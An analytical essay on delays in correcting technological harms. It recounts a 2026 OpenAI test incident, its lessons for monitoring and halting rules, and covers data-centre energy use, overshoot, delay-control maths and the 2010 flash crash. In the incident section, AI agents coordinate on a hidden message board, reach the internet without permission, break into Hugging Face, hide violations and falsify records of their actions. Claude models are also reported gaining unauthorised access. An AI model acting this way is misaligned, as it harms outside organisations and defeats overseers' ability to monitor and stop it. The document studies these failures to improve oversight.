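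In its preliminary report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, warned that governments might get clear evidence only after their chance to use it had passed. A UN explainer, UNRIC's *AI explained*, says instead that the technology may have moved on before governments have enough data. In Collingridge's dilemma, a technology becomes harder to change as knowledge about it grows. With AI, the knowledge may also go out of date, because a careful study of last year's models may be of little use for understanding this year's. UNRIC adds that more than 40 sets of AI rules and guidelines already exist around the world, but that people rarely test whether they work. Governments therefore seldom learn from the corrections they have already tried.

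In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic waited before seeking detailed rules because it could not tell what form the risks would take and thought early legislation would probably miss the important ones. It supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents, so that legislators would have evidence when they needed it. Amodei now thinks that evidence exists, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and governments to have the power to block unsafe ones.

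That approach is a reasonable response to the evidence dilemma, since disclosure rules are easy to reverse and shorten the next two steps. But the early responses still lagged behind AI. Amodei worries that they are "at least a year out of step" with it, though this figure is his judgment, not a calculation. These rules would also bind the company he leads, which could afford the testing more easily than a small rival could, so legislators have reason to seek the same evidence from people with less at stake.

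### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Companies can usually decide faster than parliaments, and they can watch their own systems directly. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a test of how much that helps. OpenAI was giving its models a cybersecurity evaluation so hard that some tasks may have been impossible. To measure what the models could do, it had switched off some safeguards that its public products use. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the open internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

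| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Others soon turn the service into a message board. |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices this and some of the messages. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board. They advise that the test need not stop. |
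| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use crashes the service. OpenAI takes it offline and cancels the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents have a new message board and internet access again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security breach. |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
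| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and makes its role public. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models behind most of the attack. |

OpenAI went through the five steps twice. The first time, it took two weeks to notice the behaviour and another 40 days to respond effectively. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, attributes the delay to a lack of understanding, because engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until July. That explanation fits the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July, who did not realise that the message board existed or what it meant. It doesn't fully fit the events of 27 June. By then, on-call staff had traced an alert to agents that were using the service as a message board, and still advised against stopping. They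 had much of the information they needed, but failed at the decision step. OpenAI's shorter public account omits this episode, as its timeline skips from 26 June to 4 July.

The first correction failed about a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI had closed the routes the agents had used, which also wiped their message board. But it had trained the model during the weeks the earlier board existed, and closing the routes did not change what the model had learned. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules had a similar weakness, since they addressed only the part of the problem that people understood at the time.

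In the second round, detection took eleven days, from 8 to 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert and identified the link to Hugging Face a day later, when the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. It found and shut down the last version of the model on 29 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 50 AI agents joined their main message board within hours of its first message. They began attacking Hugging Face less than three days after that message, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so its response cannot have ended it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI,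 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a similar attack on a bank or a hospital could have had more serious consequences.

METR's team based these findings on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning, but it had AI agents do much of the analysis. METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so the dates when OpenAI's staff saw things and made decisions come from the company's own account. OpenAI had an interest in looking competent, which makes its admission about 27 June more credible. The company also conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

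The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, quotes the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio on three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present at OpenAI. The panel agreed that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices and that safeguards were advancing more slowly than capabilities. It was more concerned that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety rules and hide the violations. It said this was "not only a question of speed", because safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the end of this incident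 as evidence that people could control more capable agents.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief turns a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and neglects the established remedy of holding companies liable. The timeline gives them a good deal of support. A company that expected to pay for the damage would have had a stronger reason to stop the test on 27 June, and stopping it required no advance in AI research. But the panel's concern explains why the behaviour came back so soon after OpenAI intervened, and theirs does not. Better management could have stopped the agents weeks earlier, but OpenAI would still have had a model that looked for ways around its restrictions.

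### When slowness protects people

In 1960 a drug company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data. While the company waited, doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and it never went on general sale in the United States. Her delay saved many American children from harm because the drug had to stay off the market until its maker could show that it was safe. Leaded petrol stayed on sale until its critics could show that it was unsafe, so the delay in that case exposed millions of American children to harm.

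AI is mostly in the position of leaded petrol, because companies may generally develop and release models while governments study them, and people remain exposed to any harm in the meantime. Amodei's proposal would move the most powerful models somewhat closer to the position of thalidomide, because a government could block a model that failed its tests. Such a check would do less about harm that occurs before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which was driven by a model OpenAI never intended to release.

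Amodei fears that a flood of good drug candidates discovered with AI's help would overwhelm the regulatory process, which already takes a typical drug seven to eight years to get through. Delay in this case withholds benefits, which is the argument that advocates of speed make about AI in general. Amodei suggests that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting, say, a computer simulation in place of an animal test. They could then adopt such methods as soon as they work, without lowering the standard of proof.

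Deliberation also improves rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use and had no specific provisions for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which have no single use. Legislators added them during the negotiations. If the EU had passed the Act within a year, it would have had to amend it almost immediately. But the rest of the Act would have applied sooner, and the EU can amend a law in months, as it did with the Omnibus.

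In the EEA's 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged only four to be needless regulation. Many of the others were real risks, or ones on which the evidence was still unsettled. At least in health and environmental policy, this weakens the usual argument for acting slowly, that haste often leads governments to regulate harmless things. But a count of false alarms would not capture the other danger of acting early, the one Bengio and colleagues have in mind, which is choosing the wrong remedy for a real hazard and then keeping it.

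### Which steps could be shorter

Detection is the easiest step to speed up without sacrificing deliberation. OpenAI was using an automatic review system on its public products but not on these tests. After the incident, it ran the system on records of the agents' behaviour and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The result does not show how often the system would have raised false alarms, and staff who receive too many alerts learn to dismiss them.

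Companies can also learn from one another. When OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look. The UN panel's summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* concludes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Aviation dealt with this by having airlines and pilots report incidents, even when nobody was hurt.

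Some developments slow the detection of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss a dangerous ability before release. Agents at OpenAI also tampered with records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. More monitoring helps only if the records are reliable.

Understanding a harm is hard to speed up. Three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI had more material than they could read, and they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Better AI tools should help with this, and early access for outsiders certainly would. But with lead and asbestos, the slow part was finding out what years of exposure do to people, and faster analysis cannot produce that evidence before the years have passed.

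Institutions can make many of their decisions in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed beforehand, so nobody has to make the choice in a panic. On a Toyota production line, any worker may pull a cord to stop the line without fear of punishment. An AI company could similarly rule that any unauthorised contact between agents stops a test until someone senior approves a restart. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have stopped on 27 June at the latest. A false alarm would lose only some testing time. A pre-set rule suits harms that somebody has already imagined, so it would not have helped with lead's effects on the brain in 1923.

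People need enough time to check what they are building for harms that nobody has imagined. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every AI laboratory publish the time it takes to build a system and the time it takes to check it. If building time kept falling and checking time did not, outsiders could see that checking was falling behind. But a laboratory could shorten its checking time by checking less, so someone outside the company would also have to judge whether the checks were any good.

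## Ecological feedback and the build-out of data centres

Most social feedback starts when someone suffers or spots a harm and chooses to respond, as Hugging Face did when it announced the July break-in, or as people do when they complain, sue, vote or buy elsewhere. Ecological feedback starts with a physical change, such as in a lake or the atmosphere, and people learn of it only if somebody measures the right thing and takes the result seriously. The satellite readings of the ozone hole were not taken seriously at first.

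Signs of ecological harm also tend to appear late, because many harms depend on how much of a substance has built up over the years, and each year's release adds only a little. Some effects continue after their cause has stopped, as damage to the ozone layer has persisted since spray cans containing CFCs were phased out.

Ecological feedback can worsen a change as well as correct it. In hotter summers people buy more air conditioners, and where power stations burn coal or gas, the extra demand for electricity warms the climate further. The journalist Simon Evans (2026) reports that cooling will drive more than 40% of the growth in the world's useful energy demand up to 2035, according to the latest outlook from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics and makes projections.

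### Overshoot

The best-known account of how late signals affect a growing society is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. Their computer model, World3, simulated how population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another. They concluded that if people kept pursuing economic growth regardless of environmental damage, society would decline sharply in the first half of the 21st century, as Herrington (2022) recounts in *The Limits to Growth model*.

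Meadows, Randers and Meadows define overshoot as a system growing so large so quickly that it exceeds its limits. It has three causes: rapid growth, a limit that the system cannot safely pass, and a delay or mistake in how people perceive the limit and respond to it. Fishing fleets are a simple example. Owners keep ordering boats while catches are good, and by the time catches fall, the fleet can take far more fish than the stock can replace. The delay may come from inattention, faulty data, a wrong theory or deliberate deception, or from momentum, when people see the limit but cannot stop quickly.

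In a 1997 essay republished by the AYE Conference, Donella Meadows wrote that a delay is critical "relative to rates of change". If pollution grows by 2% a year, a response that comes five years late meets a problem about 10% larger, but if pollution doubles every year, the problem is 32 times as large. Many delays, such as the decades a forest takes to grow, are also hard to shorten. According to the summary *Leverage Points*, Meadows therefore saw more leverage in slowing the growth so that technologies and prices can keep up.

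### Do prices respond sooner?

EBSCO's reference article on the book lists innovation and the discovery of new resources among critics' objections. Economists also objected that the model left out prices, the quickest signal of scarcity people have. Robert Solow made this complaint about such models in 1973. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises long before the last mine closes. Manufacturers then use less of it or switch to aluminium, and mining companies look for more. None of them has to understand the world's copper supply to respond this way. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper ten years later, after inflation, and he won on all five. He was partly lucky with the dates, because metal prices swing widely.

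The reply is that prices reflect the scarcity only of things that somebody owns and sells. A factory that buys copper pays more as copper runs out, but in most places it can still emit carbon dioxide for little or nothing. A rising price can even speed up the damage, for example by making it profitable to catch the last fish. The modellers also ran World3 with twice the resources. Growth lasted longer, but pollution then caused the decline instead, so assuming more resources does not remove the problem.

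Herrington compared real-world data with four scenarios from the model. The two that fitted best were the one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with exceptionally fast technological improvement, which ends in a milder decline. This supports the book less than it may seem to, because the scenarios had barely begun to diverge at the time of the comparison, and the two best fits differ on whether technology can prevent a collapse, which was the point in dispute between the critics and the modellers. The critics have the better case on metals and fuels. Their argument would apply to pollution that costs the polluter nothing only after someone set a price on it, which takes a political decision and is subject to the usual delays.

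### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres, where companies train and run AI models, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). That was 17% more than the year before, and consumption at data centres focused on AI rose by 50%. In April the agency expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030. By November it expected roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

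The IEA forecasts that global electricity consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. On these figures, data centres' share would grow from 1.7% to 3%, and they would account for just under a tenth of the total increase. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year, about ten times the average annual increase in data-centre demand.

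The new demand is more concentrated than global totals show. Fewer than 100 large AI sites would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as the United Kingdom uses at its peak, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's summary of the November outlook, *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than everyone there now uses at peak times, though companies will not build all of them.

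Meadows's point about relative speed applies here. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of purpose-built AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, whereas new power lines and power stations take years to approve and build. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, are stuck in queues for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

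The queues limit growth, and the IEA thinks such bottlenecks have made its most aggressive near-term projections less likely. In response, some American developers are planning their own gas-fired power stations next to their data centres, and about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building by April. Such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in the computers' load. Between 15 and 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A slow grid can therefore limit AI's growth while also making that growth more polluting.

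A better way for a data centre to avoid the queue is to accept a connection that the grid operator may restrict at busy times, and to use batteries or postpone some computing when that happens. The IEA estimates that more flexible connections, together with equipment that lets existing lines carry more power, could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of waiting projects to connect in the near term.

### Emissions, water and what people can undo

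The IEA's November outlook projects that carbon dioxide emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that gas would supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal would supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, and renewables would meet around 70% of data-centre demand in the European Union. Because electricity use doubles over the same period, emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about a sixth. Technology companies already buy large amounts of clean power, and accounted for around 40% of corporate power purchase agreements in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These purchases have not kept up with the growth in demand.

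In April the IEA projected that data-centre emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of the world's electricity-sector emissions that year. That implies about 175 million tonnes today and, at the November growth rate, roughly 300 million in 2030. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* puts data centres' share of all carbon dioxide emissions at 0.5% in 2024 and, based on an earlier IEA projection, at 1% in 2030, or 1.4% if AI grows faster. These figures cover electricity but not the manufacture of chips and buildings. World emissions might have peaked in 2025, according to Evans, so data centres could be adding to a total that is otherwise starting to fall.

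Carbon dioxide stays in the air for an unusually long time. In its 2013 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimated that 15% to 40% of the carbon dioxide people emit will remain there for more than a thousand years. Temperatures would stay roughly constant for centuries after emissions stopped. Machines can remove the gas from the air, but the cost and scale of removal make the change irreversible in practice.

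Data centres alone cause little warming, however. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45 °C of warming, so ten years of data-centre emissions at 300 million tonnes a year would warm the planet by a little over a thousandth of a degree. Data centres fit the argument's second premise, because the effects of their emissions will outlast everyone now alive, but they are a poor example of the first. Scientists detected and understood this harm decades ago, and the IEA measures data centres' contribution and revises its forecasts at least once a year. Deciding to act and replacing the equipment are still slow.

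Other effects are much easier to reverse. A company can let a power contract expire and sign a cleaner one, but a gas-fired power station is harder to give up because its owner will want to run it for decades to recover the cost. Companies that have already committed money to computing face similar pressure to keep using it.

Much of data centres' water use stops when the cooling stops. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres a year, and that this could roughly double by 2030. About a quarter of the water cooled the computers directly, and most of the rest was used to produce their energy. The world withdraws some 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water a year, so data centres' share is tiny, but a large site in a dry district can still compete with farms and households for water. If the site shuts down, a river can recover within a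 season or two, but an overpumped aquifer may take centuries to refill. Operators can save water by cooling with chillers and fans instead of evaporation, but this usually takes more electricity. On a grid that runs on fossil fuels, the extra electricity would add to lasting climate change in order to ease a local water shortage that is mostly reversible.

### Could AI cut emissions elsewhere?

AI can help grid operators carry more power on existing lines and help factories waste less fuel. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption. That is more than three times the 3.6 exajoules (1,000 TWh) of electricity that data centres may use in 2030, though the comparison ignores the fuel that power stations waste in making electricity.

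Data centres are already using electricity, while the energy savings from AI depend on thousands of energy companies and factories changing how they work. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Data are also scarce, since only 10% of the world's electricity consumption falls under open-data policies. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between the growth of AI infrastructure and reform of the systems that support it. In this case, the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe delays a benefit of AI.

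The rebound effect can shrink even the savings that people achieve, because greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people then use more of it. William Stanley Jevons described this in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. AI shows a similar pattern. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If all that electricity had gone into running models, they would have done at least 15 times as much comparable work as the year before. Not all of the growth in electricity use is rebound, since people use video generation and agents partly because they can do new things. These uses can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

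Outside the data centre, a factory that cuts its energy costs with AI can lower its prices and sell more, which uses up part of the saving. The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. That is about as large as the 3% saving, so nobody can yet say whether AI will raise or lower energy use overall. The agency expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than AI-driven growth. A government that wants the savings without the rebound can tax or cap emissions, so that cheaper energy services need not mean more carbon dioxide.

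### The ballot measures of November 2026

Voters have responded to the build-out of data centres faster than the climate has. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one of the results went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Piqua and three other towns there banned data centres entirely, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. The largest AI sites need about 500 megawatts each, so these limits would exclude them. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

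This backlash came four years after the release of ChatGPT, which is quick compared with the response to leaded petrol. But the voters were reacting to things they could see, hear or find on a bill. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, land, noise and pressure on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. The worry about bills is reasonable but doesn't hold everywhere. According to the IEA, new demand can raise prices where supply is tight and lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers then share the fixed costs.

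None of these local reasons depends on how much carbon dioxide a project would emit. A town that keeps out a data centre avoids the noise, but the developer may build it somewhere else. Emissions would then depend on the new site's grid, rising if it uses more coal and falling if it uses more wind and solar power. The bans also don't affect existing sites, and Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres. If enough towns refuse, though, they could slow the overall build-out and give grids time to catch up, which is close to what Meadows recommended.

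## When growth outruns a delayed response

Meadows argued that the danger of a delay depends on how fast things change in the meantime. Two mathematical models make this precise enough to determine when an acceleration is controllable. In one, a problem keeps growing while people correct it late. In the other, a system can cope with any amount of change but fails if the change comes too fast. Both models are far simpler than a society, and what they imply for AI depends heavily on which quantity they are applied to.

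### A correction that arrives late

A stick balanced on a fingertip falls faster the further it leans, and a person can correct the lean only after seeing it. According to *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016), balancing becomes more fragile as this delay lengthens and as the stick's centre of mass gets lower. A short stick is harder to balance than a long one because it topples sooner. Weight hardly matters, so a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick.

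The first model describes the same contest between growth and delay. Let *y* be how far something harmful, such as the number of hacked computers, has risen above an acceptable level. Left alone, *y* grows at a rate *a* in proportion to its size. People push it back with a strength *k*, also in proportion to its size, but they work from a figure that is out of date by a time *T*:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\,y(t) - k\,y(t-T)$$

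Any *k* larger than *a* brings *y* down to zero if there is no delay, but with a delay, a correction can also be too strong. People keep correcting hard after the problem has shrunk because their figures still show it at its worst, so they overshoot. Then they ease off for too long. If *k* is large enough, each swing is bigger than the last.

As the delay grows, the range between too weak and too strong narrows, and it disappears when *a* times *T* reaches 1. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, work this out for a correction that is *γ* times as strong as the growth (*γ* = *k*/*a*). The correction succeeds only if the delay is shorter than

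$$\frac{\arccos(1/\gamma)}{a\sqrt{\gamma^2-1}}$$

A correction twice as strong as the growth works with a delay of up to 0.60/*a*, but one five times as strong works only with a delay of up to 0.28/*a*. A correction barely stronger than the growth works with a delay of almost 1/*a*, though it then shrinks the problem very slowly. No correction of this kind works if the delay is 1/*a* or more.

In this model, growth is controllable if some strength of correction can bring the quantity back, given the delay people actually face. (Engineers would say "stabilisable" and use "controllable" for something slightly different.) A quantity with a doubling time *D* grows at a rate of ln 2/*D*, so the delay *T* must be less than about 1.44 doubling times. People therefore have to respond to a given level of the problem before it has grown about 2.7-fold. METR recently found that the length of tasks AI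 agents can manage doubles every four months, which puts the limit at 5.8 months. At the earlier seven-month doubling time, the limit was about ten months.

The model gives the same answer when people act at fixed intervals. In *Improved control of delayed measured systems*, the growth factor per step has to stay below 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of steps of delay. Suppose regulators act once a month on a quantity that doubles every four months, and so grows 1.19-fold a month. The model allows growth of up to 1.20-fold a month with a five-month delay but only 1.17-fold with a six-month delay, so the delay can be five months at most.

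The quantity also grows while people wait for the correction, by a factor of $2^{T/D}$. For a four-month doubling time, this gives:

| Delay | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1-fold |
| 90 days | 1.7-fold |
| 5.8 months (the limit) | 2.7-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold |

A 14-day delay does little harm at this speed. *To react or not to react?* (2014), which models how people balance a virtual stick, similarly finds that a delay much shorter than the stick's own time scale only makes the swings somewhat larger.

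The limit of 1.44 doubling times applies to corrections that people keep adjusting to the size of the problem. A complete shutdown stops the growth however late it comes, so its success depends on how much damage has built up by then and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose the damage becomes irreversible when *y* is ten times as large as it was when someone could first have noticed it. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, so with a four-month doubling time, the shutdown has to come within about 13 months of that point. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of controllable acceleration, which is growth that someone can still slow, steer or stop before its effects become irreversible. But applying it requires knowing the size at which the damage becomes permanent, which is unknown for most AI harms.

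These limits on delay don't apply to a problem that fades by itself. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) points out that a system that is already stable has no maximum tolerable delay, because it stays stable without any response.

### Acting on a forecast

People can get around the limit by responding to where the problem will be instead of where it was. In the method Kunisch and Rodrigues describe, a controller estimates the present state, adds the effect of corrections already on their way, calculates where the quantity will be when a new correction arrives, and chooses the correction to suit that value. If the forecast is perfect, the system behaves as though there were no delay, except for the growth before the first correction arrives. A parliament does something similar when it writes a law for the AI models it expects in three years.

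Forecasts go wrong, though, and their errors grow along with the quantity being forecast. An error in the starting estimate becomes 1.7 times as large over 90 days and 512 times as large over three years, again assuming a four-month doubling time. An error in the growth rate can be just as damaging. A forecast based on METR's older seven-month trend would have the length of tasks growing 35-fold in three years, while one based on the recent trend would have it growing 512-fold. Over 90 days the two trends give 1.3-fold and 1.7-fold growth, so choosing the wrong one would cause only a small error.

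Kunisch and Rodrigues limit such errors by continually comparing the estimate with new measurements. This works as long as the measurements capture what matters. In the stick-balancing paper, people looking low on a long stick find it much harder to balance than a shorter stick whose tip they can watch. A forecaster also has to know how long the correction will take. Legislators can misjudge this, as the EU did with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

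### Changes that are safe only if they are slow

In the second model, the danger comes from how fast conditions change, not how far. A system returns to a resting state after small disturbances. When conditions change, the resting state moves and the system follows slightly behind. If conditions change too fast, the system falls too far behind to return. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) called this rate-induced tipping and distinguished it from tipping caused by random shocks or by crossing a critical level. A system with a critical level tips however slowly conditions cross it, as *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) explains, but a system with only a critical rate can be safe at every level.

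In the simplest version, how far a system falls behind equals the speed of the change multiplied by the time the system needs to adjust. A college that takes two years to update its courses, in a field where a tenth of the material changes every year, will always have courses that are about a fifth out of date. If employers stop hiring its graduates once a third of the material is obsolete, the college can survive at that speed however much the field eventually changes. But if a fifth of the material changes every year, the courses will be two fifths out of date and the college will fail.

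The standard mathematical example has the state *x* change at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+rt)^2 - m$$

where *rt* is how far conditions have moved by time *t*, *r* is the speed at which they move, and *m* is a positive number that sets how resilient the system is. It is easiest to follow the combination *y* = *x* + *rt*, which measures where the system is relative to its moving surroundings.

1. Suppose conditions stop moving at any point. Then *y* changes at the rate *y*² − *m*, which is zero at −√*m* and +√*m*. The system returns to the first value after a small disturbance. The second is the edge, and beyond it *y* runs away. The distance between them is the same wherever conditions stopped, so no level is dangerous.
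2. Now let conditions move at speed *r*. This adds *r* to the rate at which *y* changes, which becomes *y*² − (*m* − *r*). The resting point and the edge move to −√(*m* − *r*) and +√(*m* − *r*), which are closer together.
3. When *r* equals *m*, the two points meet. When *r* is larger than *m*, *y* rises from every starting point and never settles. The critical rate is therefore *m*.

With *m* set to 1, the safe distance is 2 when conditions are constant and 1 when they change at a rate of 0.75. A system already under strain can tolerate only slower change. If *y* starts at 0.6, between the middle and the edge, Ashwin and colleagues' formula lowers the critical rate from 1 to 0.64. The pull back towards rest weakens as the system moves away from it, so the simple calculation from lag and adjustment time would put the critical rate too high, at 4 instead of 1.

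The equation also gives the time a failure takes. At a speed of 1.25, a system that starts at rest runs away after about 5.4 units of time, and stopping the change within the first 4.4 units would still prevent this. At a speed of 1.01, the system lasts about 30 units but hardly moves for most of that time, so an observer could easily think it was keeping up with the change. In this model, a change is controllable if someone can keep it below the critical rate or stop it while the system can still recover.

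Real societies are unlikely to have one exact rate of change above which they tip. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains that this critical rate is sharp only for a system that starts from a steady state. If the system already fluctuates, as economies do, the same rate may tip it on one occasion and not on another, so researchers can only estimate the odds.

Economists have found reasons to expect that speed itself does harm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the cost of moving workers between industries may rise with the speed of the change, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing jobs. Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026) estimates the effect of speed with a simulation that fixes how much work AI eventually takes over and varies only how quickly firms adopt it. Displaced workers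 need retraining, and the retraining system can handle only so many people a year.

In the simulation, adoption takes either 14.6 or 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. On the faster path, the queue for retraining grows, wages fall temporarily in the jobs that absorb retrained workers, and the share of displaced workers who give up and leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%. The faster path is worth its cost only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or by 12% if the calculation ignores the value of non-working time. Displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower path costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings in total. A firm that replaces workers does not pay this cost, so it may adopt AI sooner than is good for society.

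Levy Yeyati set the model to reproduce the 8%, and the 26% depends on his assumption about retraining capacity. If capacity is very scarce, many workers leave even on the slow path, and speeding up adds less harm. Losses in his model rise gradually with speed, so there is no critical rate at which the labour market suddenly fails. The model still isolates the effect of speed, which is the central issue in rate-induced tipping, because the same number of people lose their jobs on both paths.

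### The flash crash and automatic brakes

Stock markets have already faced machines that act faster than people can respond. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were falling amid worries about Greece's finances. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report by two US regulators, which says that the program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program therefore sold faster as trading grew heavier.

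Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that the Dow Jones index was already down 3.9% at 2:42 and lost a further 573 points, or 5.5%, over the next five minutes (Schapiro, 2010). By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy the futures had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds.

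The safeguard pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a preset range, which was six index points either way for this contract. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the contract was back near its earlier level.

The crash resembles rate-induced tipping more than steady exponential growth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a large part of a 75,000-contract sale within minutes. They could probably have passed on the same number of contracts over a day or two without a crash. The pause gave buyers time to arrive, and no human official could have arranged one in the 13 minutes after the program started.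 According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators' staff published their full findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

A single recovery after a pause does not prove that the pause caused it, but many individual shares and funds, which had no pause covering every exchange, kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled trades at such extreme prices, so this damage was partly reversible. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

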